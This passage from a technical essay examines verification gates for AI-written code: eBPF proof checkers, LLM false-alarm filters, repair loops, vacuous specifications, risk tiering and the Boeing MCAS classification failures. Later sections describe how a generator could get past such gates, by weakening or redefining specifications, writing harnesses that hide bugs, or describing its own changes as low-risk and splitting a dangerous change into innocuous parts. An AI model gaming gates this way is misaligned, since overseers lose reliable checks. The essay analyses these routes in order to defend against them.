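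5. A small checker inside the kernel examines every step of the proof. If the proof is correct, the verifier continues with the more precise information.

As in Dalrymple's gatekeeper design, nobody has to trust the system that searches for the proof. This leaves much less code to trust, since Sun's checker has about 5,000 lines and solvers can have more than 500,000.

Sun illustrates the process with a program that takes a random 32-bit number and replaces every bit with a copy of the first, which gives 0 or −1. The program then clears certain bits, which leaves 0 or −134. If the result equals −136, the program reads a storage location that nothing has written to, which is forbidden.

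The result can never be −136, but the verifier treats that value as possible because it tracks each bit separately and doesn't record that they all came from the same bit. When the kernel requested a proof, cvc5 returned one of 715 steps and about 17 kilobytes. The kernel's checker accepted it, and the verifier dropped the impossible branch and approved the program.

With this framework, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in about three seconds, not counting the time the solver took to find them. Cai and colleagues show that the 800-byte buffer program needs a proof of only 33 steps, based on the fact that u + (800 − u) = 800.

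Cai and colleagues describe a related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, that generates the proofs when a developer compiles the program and stores them in the program file, so the user who loads the program does not have to wait for a solver. An AI generator could similarly submit its work with certificates for the points where the checker is likely to get stuck.

### Bugs in the small checker

This design is only as safe as its proof checker. Sun had tested the checker on real programs and proofs, but when Cai and colleagues tried to describe its rules mathematically, they found 13 bugs. Some could crash the kernel or corrupt its memory, and others could let unsafe programs through. For some steps, the checker accepted any conclusion the proof gave. These steps were also common in honest proofs, making up 7.2% of the steps in one set of real programs.

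One faulty rule concerned multiplication. For ordinary numbers, if a is positive, then y × a is less than x × a exactly when y is less than x. But computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. A signed 8-bit number can only run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128 instead of giving 128. If y is 64, x is 0 and a is 2, then y × a is less than x × a, although y is greater than x.

The rule ignored this possibility, so a proof could use it to derive a false statement, and in logic anything follows from a falsehood. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a proof of any condition. They also confirmed that a Linux kernel running the checker accepted forged certificates. Sun's patches made the framework available only to privileged users, which would have limited the opportunities for attack. An AI system that searches for certificates the checker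 will accept might also find such a flaw without anyone intending it.

In response, Cai and colleagues built Keel, a replacement checker with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the condition is impossible. They also proved that Keel never corrupts memory and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. Keel rejected the forged certificates and accepted every valid one that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 more. It was also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall in the kernel.

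The proof that Keel's C code matches its mathematical description is 52,398 lines long. AI tools helped write it, but the researchers did not have to trust those tools because the proof assistant Lean checked the result. Adding a new rule is much easier, and the 13 rules they added took a median of 35 lines each. Keel still relies on the eBPF verifier to produce the right condition, on the compiler, and on the researchers' description of how the kernel behaves.

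Linux has adopted little of this work. Sun submitted the framework in November 2025 as a request for comments, and a year later Cai and colleagues had to add the patches to Linux 6.19 themselves to test it. They hope Keel will be adopted. Kernel maintainers have merged the central operation of Vishwanathan and colleagues' test for contradictions, which is a far smaller change. Developers who need the larger gains in precision may therefore still have to restructure their programs.

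### Asking a language model which alarms are false

A language model can read an alarm and the surrounding code and judge whether the alarm is false. This takes much less work than building a specialised checker or a proof system, and it works for almost any program. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent runs a bug finder on every code change, and a person spends about 10 minutes reviewing each alarm. If that person considers the alarm false, a second person repeats the review.

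The researchers collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false and 105 pointed to real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, gives a language model information from program analysis about whether execution can reach the suspected error. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. On average, each alarm took at most about a minute and cost at most 12 cents.

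Du and colleagues describe the method as keeping "high recall", meaning that it retained most of the real bugs. Recall was 75% to 88%, so the method discarded roughly 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs. The version that retained the most bugs, which used Claude Opus 4, would have saved reviewers about 50 to 100 hours on false alarms but hidden about 13 real bugs.

Adding such a filter to a sound gate would make the gate unsound. If each bug represents one unsafe change, a filter that discards 12% of the bugs lets through as many unsafe changes as a 12% bypass rate would. The filter may still be worthwhile for a company that uses an unsound bug finder and cannot review every alarm anyway, because reviewers can then spend their time on the alarms most likely to matter.

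Dismissing an alarm is harder to justify than confirming one, because confirming a bug takes only one execution that triggers it, while dismissing an alarm means ruling out every such execution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android driver that both a language model and human reviewers had missed. Before copying numbers into an array with 16 places, the code checks that a user-supplied count is at most 16. This appears safe, but the program later shortens the count from 64 bits to 32. A large negative count passes the check and becomes 17 when shortened, so the program writes past the end of the array.

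### Letting a sound checker make the decision

Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, a system that uses a language model but does not let the model dismiss alarms. A precise analysis of an entire Linux driver would often take too long, so the model writes a harness, a short program that sets up the conditions needed to analyse the code around one alarm. Eva, a sound checker, then analyses the harness together with that code. EVIDENT removes the alarm only if Eva proves that the error cannot occur there.

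The model could still hide a bug by writing a bad harness. In the Android example, it might assume that the count is between 0 and 16, the sensible values. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, although the real driver has one. EVIDENT therefore requires the harness to allow every value that each numeric input's type can hold.

It also runs three checks on the harness. The first looks for setup code that narrows an input before the driver receives it. The second checks whether Eva reached the suspicious operation, since a harness that fails early would raise no alarm there. The third looks for steps the harness skipped along the dangerous value's path, as reported by the original bug finder. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness, and the alarm stays if the repair doesn't succeed.

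The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alarms from Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With each of four language models, it removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms (48.8% to 63.8%) and none of the confirmed bugs. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an earlier filter called BugLens and the coding agent Codex, which both leave the decision to a model, missed 27.5% to 45% of the bugs. The researchers then removed parts of EVIDENT to see which ones mattered.

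| Method, using GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex decides | 124 | 18 |
| BugLens decides | 127 | 14 |
| Codex decides, with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 decides after seeing EVIDENT's harness and Eva's results | 98 | 4 |
| Eva decides, but the model chooses the input values and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |
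| Eva decides with full input ranges, but nothing checks the harness | 99 | 1 |
| Complete EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

Giving GPT-5.5 the final decision made the results worse on both counts, even though it could see Eva's findings. In three of the four cases where it discarded a real bug, it was wrong about how C handles integers. Letting the model choose the input values removed more false alarms, but the narrower set of values also made Eva miss real bugs.

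Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare these methods because it treats keeping a false alarm and discarding a real bug as equally bad. For a safety gate, discarding a real bug is usually much worse. BugLens classified more of the alarms correctly than EVIDENT (76.5% against 71%), but that does not show it is the better choice for a gate.

EVIDENT's precision takes time, about 10 minutes per alarm when the cases run one after another, though separate machines can run them in parallel. With GPT-5.5, it also left 58 false alarms. Some remained because Eva could not prove a fact that was in the code, and others because the harness used simplified versions of functions that the driver calls.

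It is encouraging that no bugs were missed, but the sample contained only 40. Even with a random sample of that size, a true miss rate of about 7% would produce no misses in roughly one test out of 20, and 39 of these bugs came from a single bug finder. The researchers also developed the harness checks on the same 200 alarms, though with a different language model, so the checks may work less well on new code.

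More fundamentally, the checks do not prove that the harness includes every execution that could trigger the error. For example, a harness could allow two inputs their full ranges but wrongly assume that one is always smaller than the other. It could also let Eva reach every step on the reported route without letting any one execution follow the whole route. Li and colleagues designed the checks to catch honest mistakes, not models that deliberately try to evade them.

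EVIDENT gives a weaker guarantee than the eBPF framework, although both combine an untrusted helper with a checker. In the eBPF framework, the kernel derives the condition from the program itself, and the solver supplies only the proof. In EVIDENT, the language model writes part of the program that Eva analyses, so a proof about the harness may not hold for the real driver. To give a formal gate the same assurance, EVIDENT would need a proof that the harness leaves out no dangerous execution. Li and colleagues point out that nobody could produce such a proof without analysing the whole driver precisely, which is the slow work that the harness is meant to avoid.

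## Explaining rejections and letting the generator repair its output

Even a fast gate with no false rejections has to refuse unsafe outputs, and somebody then has to find and fix the problem. Many tool builders think this would take little effort if the checker explained what was missing from the proof and the generator repaired its output and resubmitted it.

In the earlier bypass example, the developer spent two hours on each rejection. Suppose an agent now spends 20 minutes trying to repair each rejected change, including the new checks, and succeeds three times out of four. The developer still spends two hours on each of the rest. Handling a rejection then takes 20 + 0.25 × 120 = 50 minutes on average, so complying takes 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 minutes, compared with 27 for a bypass. The developer has reason to use the gate, even though it rejects as many first submissions as before.

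### Where a check fails and where the proof was lost

An agent can only make such repairs if it knows what to change. A checker usually reports the point where it got stuck, but the mistake may lie much earlier. One of the test programs for Linux's eBPF verifier handles a network packet roughly like this:

```
p = the address where the packet's data starts
if the packet ends before p + 4, stop
call a function that may move the packet's data
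write a 4-byte number at p
```

After the second line, the verifier can prove that a write at p would stay inside the packet. The third line invalidates that proof because the data may no longer be at p. The verifier rejects the program at the fourth line with its traditional message, "R7 invalid mem access 'scalar'", meaning that it now treats the value in register 7, which holds p, as an ordinary number and not as an address. A programmer who looks only at the fourth line will see nothing wrong with it. The program needs to fetch the address again after the third line and repeat the length check.

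In August 2026 Linus Torvalds merged a redesign of these messages into Linux. The new format, described in Dwivedi's notes in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026), adds the reason for the failure, the events that led to it and a suggested repair. For the packet program, the events include the call that may have moved the data. One motive for the redesign was that unclear errors slow down AI agents, which could otherwise write and test programs much faster than people. The redesign covers only selected errors so far.

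A separate tool called bpfix extracts similar information from the log that the verifier already produces. It finds where a program established the necessary proof and where that proof was lost. To find out how much the existing messages helped programmers, bpfix's developers reproduced 235 rejections. The program contained a real error in 81% of them, and the source code was correct in the other 19%. Of all the rejections, 47% returned only EINVAL, a generic code for an invalid argument, and one message covered nine different causes.

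Two programs from Stack Overflow show why a shared message is a problem. Both read from a network packet, and both produced the "invalid mem access" message above. In the first, the developer calculated a header's position from the lengths of the parts before it but forgot to add the packet's starting address. The second program found the right address and checked that it was inside the packet, but the compiler translated the code into a form in which the verifier could not confirm this. The first developer has to correct the program's logic, while the second only has to change how the compiler translates it. An agent that sees only the message could easily damage the correct program while trying to repair it.

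If the 81% figure is typical, a perfectly precise verifier would prevent fewer than one in five rejections, so better explanations might save developers more time than greater precision. But the figure may not be typical, because at least some of the cases come from Stack Overflow, where people tend to post problems they could not solve themselves.

### Whether better explanations lead to more repairs

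In the bpfix evaluation, language models also tried to repair 75 broken programs, 35 of them based on code from open-source projects. Each model received either the verifier's raw log or bpfix's diagnostic. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted the program and it then passed tests of its behavior.

Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of the 75 programs at the first attempt with the raw log, and 38 with the diagnostic. After one retry, in which the model could learn from its first failure, the totals rose to 30 with the log and 44 with the diagnostic. The diagnostic therefore helped this model more than a retry did. Qwen2.5 3B, a much smaller model, repaired no programs with the raw log, 8 with the diagnostic, and 10 with the diagnostic and a retry.

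The results for GLM 5.2 are less clear. Its first-attempt repairs rose from 28 to 38, and its two totals after a retry were 52 and 47. The developers call this the same pattern, which suggests that the 52 came from using the diagnostic, but their wording could also mean the opposite. Either way, GLM 5.2 made more repairs with the raw log and two attempts than with the diagnostic and one. A strong model may be able to make up for a poor message by trying again, although each extra attempt requires another check.

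Finding the right place to change is also hard in ordinary code. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) used tests instead of proofs to check whether models had fixed security flaws. Feedback from the tests led to more fixes. Among the flaws that remained, the model had tried to repair the wrong part of the program in typically 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language.

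### The repair loop

A system that sends rejections back to the generator follows a simple algorithm:

1. The generator produces an output, along with any hints the checker needs to prove it safe.
2. The checker tries to prove that the output meets the specification. If it succeeds, the gate admits the output.
3. If it fails, it returns either a counterexample, which is a specific case where the output breaks the specification, or the statement it could not prove.
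4. The generator uses this feedback to revise the output or the hints, and the checker tries again.
5. If the generator uses up its budget of attempts, the loop stops and the gate refuses the output.

A genuine counterexample means that the output has to change, but an unproved statement may mean only that the checker needs help. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny program that uses a loop to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Its specification requires the result to equal n(n + 1)/2. The program is correct, but Dafny cannot run the loop for every possible n, so it needs a loop invariant, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that the total after i steps equals i(i + 1)/2. If the generator adds this line, Dafny accepts the program it had wrongly rejected, and the program still does the same thing.

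AxDafny's generator receives Dafny's error messages, its previous attempt and a summary of lessons from earlier attempts. Breen and colleagues allowed it 20 attempts per task. *SkillForge* (2026), another system for Dafny, classifies each error and then applies a repair routine designed for that type.

| System and task | Success with one attempt | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|
| SkillForge, writing verified programs | 71.3% | 83.1% within two iterations, about 91.6% in total |
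| AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding missing proof hints to 782 programs | 68.5% | 92.7% within 20 attempts |
| AxDafny with GPT-5.5, solving 250 competition problems | 11.6% | 56.4% within 20 attempts |

AxDafny's single-attempt figures come from the language model working alone, so other parts of the system may account for some of the improvement. Most of the gain on the proof-hint task came in the first five attempts. Only 2.8% of SkillForge's programs needed four or more rounds. Later attempts continued to help on the competition problems, where the generator had to write both the program and the proof, but AxDafny still solved only 28% of the hardest ones.

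How a system uses the feedback also matters. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) tested a repair loop for Verus, the verification tool for Rust, on 11 modules containing 129 functions. A simple loop gave OpenAI's o1 model the failed code and the error message and asked it to try again, up to 13 times, and verified 52 functions. VeriStruct used the same model but generated each kind of annotation separately and had specialised instructions for common errors. It verified 128 functions with at most five repair rounds, and no module took more than about 12 minutes. These are old results from a small benchmark, and newer models may need less guidance.

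Feedback can also make a model's work worse. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) checked repairs to 50 cloud configuration files with a policy scanner, which looks for known violations but doesn't produce proofs. With feedback, Anthropic's Sonnet model fixed 15 files that it had failed to fix without it. But it failed in three other cases where it had succeeded without feedback, because it overcorrected after a failed first attempt and never recovered. Across the models tested, a third retry added only about 2 percentage points to the success rate.

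### A repair loop in a commercial product

Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with an organisation's written policy and can serve as part of such a loop. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the system first translates the question and answer into logic and then applies the policy's formal rules.

Suppose a company offers parental leave to employees with at least a year of service. If a chatbot tells someone with eight months' service that they qualify, the checks can report that the answer contradicts the rule, and the application asks the language model to rewrite it. If the employee has not mentioned their length of service, the answer may be right or wrong, and the application can ask for the missing fact. AWS's integration guide recommends validating the new answer in both cases. AWS's *Automated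 Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation* (February 2026) provides an example application that repeats this process, starting with the highest-priority findings.

The checks return findings but never block an answer, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* They act as a gate only if the customer's application withholds the answers that fail. The guarantee also depends on an accurate translation. If the system translates "eight months" as a year, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim.

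### Whether repeated attempts find gaps in the specification

The main objection to repair loops is that they give the generator many chances to produce an output that passes the gate but isn't what anyone wanted. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing such an output, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The 1% could come from a rule missing from the specification or from a bug in a supposedly sound checker. Repeated attempts make these weaknesses more dangerous, and a generator that learns from feedback may find them faster than one that guesses independently each time.

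The 18% figure also assumes that the generator never finds a correct answer, which would end the loop. If each attempt has a chance p of producing a correct output that passes and a chance q of producing a wrong one that passes, the chance that n attempts end with a wrong output in use is

q ÷ (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ).

With q at 1% and 20 attempts, the chance that a wrong output gets through is only about 3% for a task where p is 30%. If p is also 1%, the chance is about 17%, and half the outputs that get through are wrong. If the task is impossible, the chance is 18%, and every output that gets through is wrong. Repair loops are therefore riskiest on the tasks that generators find hardest, where extra attempts are also most tempting.

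The bpfix experiment shows how common such outputs can be when a specification covers only part of what people want. When Qwen3.6 had the diagnostic, the verifier accepted 64 of its 75 first attempts, but 26 of the accepted programs failed the later tests. The verifier was right to accept them, because its specification covers only kernel safety, not the program's purpose. A network filter that lets all traffic through could satisfy it. A loop that stopped as soon as the verifier accepted a program would have delivered all 26 as finished repairs.

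### A safety property with nothing in it

A specification can also fail by being vacuous, meaning it is true only because it never applies to anything. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, found such a case while verifying PocketFlow, software that carries out the actions an AI agent requests. They wanted to prove that PocketFlow would enforce a safety policy whatever the agent requested. One agent's policy allowed it to read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

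Language models wrote the specification and the proof. Before the final check, each specification had to pass three gates. The first checked that Dafny could read it. The second removed most of the proof's content and required Dafny to reject what was left, because a specification that an almost empty proof can satisfy is very weak. The third inserted a plausible mistake into the proof and required Dafny to reject that too.

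The problem arose with an agent that answered questions using retrieved documents. The researchers' template for safety properties had no fields for this agent's actions. In one version of the experiment, the language model had access to the agent's code while writing the safety property, detected the mismatch, and left the relevant field empty. The resulting property was like a rule that every file in a log must come from the workspace when the system never writes to the log. Such a rule is true no matter which files the agent reads. The specification passed all three gates, and Dafny verified it.

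The gates missed the problem because they tested a different part of the proof from the one containing the empty rule. Moon and Varshney do not attribute the case to repeated attempts, and there is no sign that the model was trying to cheat. The case still matters for repair loops because a loop that stops at the first success would have stopped at this proof.

### Closing the gaps

Moon and Varshney propose an additional check for vacuous rules. For each safety rule, the system would have to show that the agent can reach at least one state in which the rule applies to something. In the log example, some possible run would have to put a file in the log. The check would catch a vacuous rule, but not one that applies to the wrong things or omits an important case.

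Hiding the code from the model also helped. When Moon and Varshney did this, the model used the template's field to stand for the document agent's own actions, and the resulting rule had content. They had hidden the code for another reason, to stop the model from presenting the code's existing behavior as the specification.

A more common safeguard prevents the generator from changing the specification during repair. Otherwise the easiest way to pass may be to weaken the specification. AxDafny compares each new file with the original and rejects it if any original requirement is missing. It also rejects commands that tell Dafny to accept a claim without proof. These checks are not quite enough, because a generator could change what a requirement means without changing its wording. If the specification says that a payment must be "valid", for example, the generator could redefine every payment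 as valid. AxDafny therefore uses a second language model to look for such changes. That model can make mistakes, so a stricter gate would keep the definitions in a file that the generator cannot edit.

A fixed specification may still have been too weak from the start. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave models several attempts at each problem, then manually reviewed every verified program to make sure its specification captured what the problem required. Manual review works for a benchmark but would put much of the friction back into a gate that handles thousands of changes.

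Held-out tests, which the generator never sees, are easier to automate. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified solutions to the easy and medium competition problems on the competition's original tests. Only 38 of 127 passed. The rest ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The programs met their specifications, but the specifications did not limit running time, and slow programs can be easier to verify. Translating Dafny into Python caused some of the slowness.

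The tests must stay hidden from the generator to be useful in this way. If the loop sends back their results, the generator can learn to pass those particular tests, just as it learns to satisfy the checker. VeriStruct shows its unit tests to the model because the model writes the specifications and needs examples of what the code should do. Those tests help rule out trivial specifications, but they are not independent evidence that the final result is right.

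Gate owners can also limit the number of attempts. At a 1% risk per attempt, stopping after five reduces the chance of a wrong output passing from 18% to about 5%. On AxDafny's proof-hint task, five attempts gave most of the benefit. A limit loses more correct solutions on hard problems, where later attempts still produce many of them. An owner who wants those solutions could allow more attempts but send anything that passes late to a human reviewer, since an output that passes after many failures is more likely to have passed for the wrong reason.

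## Setting strictness by risk, and what happens when the risk is misjudged

Faster checking, fewer false alarms and automatic repair all make a strict gate easier to use, but many risk managers would rather use it less often. Most of what an AI system produces can do little harm. A coding agent that rewords a help page is unlikely to hurt anyone, while an edit to the code that moves customers' money could be ruinous. An organisation can therefore keep the slow, strict check for the few outputs that could do serious damage and give the rest a quick one.

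Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 changes, of which 500 affect payments or customer data. The strict check takes 30 minutes, and a light check, which only runs some tests, takes 1 minute. Sending everything through the strict check means a 30-minute wait for every change. With two tiers, the average wait is

0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.45 minutes,

which is 92% less, and the company doesn't have to improve its checker at all. The 9,500 changes in the light tier also avoid the strict checker's false rejections. But developers who work on the other 500 wait as long as before. Tiering does not shorten the wait for the changes where a bypass would be most dangerous.

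### How engineers assign a tier

The usual measure of risk combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. A change with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €1 million has an expected cost of €1,000, the same as one with a 1-in-10 chance of losing €10,000. Likelihood is hard to estimate for new AI-written code, since the check is meant to find out whether the code is faulty. Severity is often easier to judge, because it depends mainly on what the code can affect.

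Aviation engineers start from severity. In a functional hazard assessment, they list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing used "major" for a failure that had a remote probability and could reduce the crew's control, remove a backup or increase the crew's workload.

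The class determines the safety requirements for the equipment, the crew's procedures and their training, and it affects how carefully engineers must work. Estimates of how often parts fail do not cover design mistakes, so engineers look for those through a disciplined process, development assurance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel the FAA convened, recommends linking development assurance closely to the classification of failures, so that a failure's class sets the rigour of development and verification. A lower class therefore means less work throughout a project.

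A few classification mistakes can undo much of the benefit. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 changes are unsafe. Twenty of these belong in the strict tier and would cost €1 million each if they got into use, while the other 180 belong in the light tier and would cost €1,000 each. The strict check catches every unsafe change and the light check catches half. If every change is in the right tier, 90 unsafe changes get into use on average and cost €90,000. If two of the dangerous changes are put in the light tier by mistake, one of them gets through on average, and the expected cost rises to €1.09 million. The cost is about 12 times as high even though 99.98% of the changes were classified correctly.

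Tiering could still be safer than one strict gate that people often bypass. If developers bypassed such a gate for a quarter of their changes, about five of the 20 dangerous ones would get into use. With tiers and the two mistakes above, the expected number is 1 + 18b, where b is the bypass rate in the strict tier, so tiering is safer only if b is below about 22%. The company might keep b that low because it can watch 500 changes more closely than 10,000, but the shorter average wait does not guarantee it.

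### How Boeing classified MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an organisation can follow a tiered process and still give a dangerous system too little scrutiny. The aircraft's new engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when this angle was high. False sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

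Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. The NTSB found that Boeing classified this failure as major in normal flight because it expected pilots to deal with it. It assumed they would notice the nose dropping or the trim wheel turning, pull back on the control column, and adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the column. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

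Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The NTSB examined both accidents and a flight that the Lion Air aircraft had completed safely the day before it crashed. The crews responded differently on each flight, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

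The time pilots needed to react was also uncertain. In a 2020 report, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described simulator tests from 2012 in which one Boeing pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the result catastrophic. The severity class Boeing assigned to a failure depended heavily on assumptions such as how quickly pilots would react.

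| Failure and assumption | Boeing's assessment |
|---|---|
| MCAS activates wrongly in normal flight | Major |
| MCAS activates wrongly in a high-speed test turn; trained crew reacts in about 4 seconds | Hazardous |
| Same turn; pilot takes more than 10 seconds | Catastrophic |
| MCAS fails, and the crew gets a warning | Minor |
| MCAS fails, and the crew gets no warning | Major |

The last two rows come from an email summarising a 2014 meeting, and the others come from formal assessments or internal technical documents. After the 2012 tests, an engineer asked colleagues whether they should call the failure hazardous or "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing mentioned the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it.

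In its guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. The Joint Authorities panel, which the committee quotes, found no studies to support the agency's guidance on reaction times. Boeing relied on the FAA's assumption even though the company's own tests gave it some reason for doubt.

Classification also affected the hardware. Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. Boeing's assessment did not rate a wrong activation as dangerous enough to require a backup sensor. The sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. An earlier version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and could move the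 stabilizer only once per activation, with limited power.

### What happened when MCAS became more powerful

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS operate at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

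Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing reassessed the risk. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the change and that the classification stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed, and had not adequately reviewed its design assumptions. Both can be true, since a company can repeat a test without revising everything that depends on it. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an analyst's blog post, argues that Boeing assumed a movement of 0.6 units in every case. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's account, in which the assessment covered a wrong activation up to MCAS's maximum authority.

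The blog post also quotes the panel's finding that Boeing considered several wrong MCAS activations no worse than one. Boeing reasoned that the pilot would correct the stabilizer after each activation, so the next would start from a safe position. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully correct the last few movements.

Some Boeing staff had noticed parts of the problem. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was working against attempts to trim the aircraft, and another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Staff at a meeting that month concluded that other systems would react to a false sensor reading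 and that MCAS did not need a redesign to handle it.

The FAA was only partly aware of the change. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not pointed out the revisions to the agency's certification engineers, although FAA flight-test staff knew of MCAS's wider range (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider range many times.

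The agency initially kept the right to approve the safety analysis that covered MCAS's control of the stabilizer, but in December 2016, nine months after the redesign, it passed that right to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. By then, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to the company.

### Presenting MCAS as an addition to an old system

Several judgements determined how much work the aircraft would need, including the hazard class and whether MCAS counted as a new function. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees feared that if they emphasised MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system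 that also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan.

The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had expressly called it new. The Joint Authorities panel still believed that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer. The panel thought that paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots control with the column.

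The 2013 minutes establish that employees chose their description to avoid extra work. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that dealt with pilot manuals and training. How far the intent to mislead regulators extended within Boeing remains disputed. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the Democrats who led the House investigation, argued that the minutes revealed a deliberate plan by several people to play down MCAS. The Justice Department had concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The House staff themselves wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing's omissions were deceptive or reflected poor judgement.

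Republican leaders on the committee drew a different lesson, saying in *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The Department of Transportation's inspector general partly agreed, finding in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its limitations had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

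The evidence of Boeing's motive mostly concerns training and whether MCAS was new. The 2013 minutes do not show that anyone deliberately chose a lower hazard class. Boeing could have made its errors in classifying the hazard because it sincerely trusted pilots and the guidance encouraged that trust.

### Misclassification as a form of bypass

When the risk tier decides how much checking an output gets, lowering the tier saves the same work as bypassing the gate. An unsafe change placed in too low a tier avoids the check meant for it, so misclassification is a form of bypass. It is harder to notice than other forms because the records show that the change passed a check.

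Classifying a change as low-risk can also be more tempting than bypassing the gate. In the earlier bypass example, complying took the developer 34 minutes on average, and bypassing the gate was equivalent to losing 27. Suppose the developer can instead spend 2 minutes explaining why the change is low-risk and 1 minute on the light check. Adding the same 10 minutes for expected harm brings the total to 13. The risk of a sanction is close to zero, because the developer has followed the procedure and made a defensible judgement. The improvements that made complying more attractive than an ordinary bypass reduced it to 22 or 26 minutes, which would not be enough here.

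Classifying a failure often means choosing among several plausible assumptions, and a team with a deadline has a reason to choose the one that creates less work. If the strict check becomes slower, more borderline cases may end up in the light tier, even if everyone is honest and no one decides to evade the check.

AI agents could create the same problem if they classify their own work. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks quickly might teach it to describe its changes so that they get the light check. An agent could also divide a dangerous change into harmless-looking parts. For example, it might first add an unused procedure that can send payments, and later submit a one-line edit that calls it. If the gate classifies each submission by its size or immediate effect, both could get the light check.

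### Keeping dangerous work out of the light tier

One defence is to reclassify a system whenever its authority changes. A gate can treat a risk tier like a stored proof, which is valid only while everything it depends on stays the same. A tier would depend on what the system may access, how much it can change, how often it can act, and who is expected to catch its mistakes. Giving an agent permission to issue refunds would then automatically invalidate its old tier.

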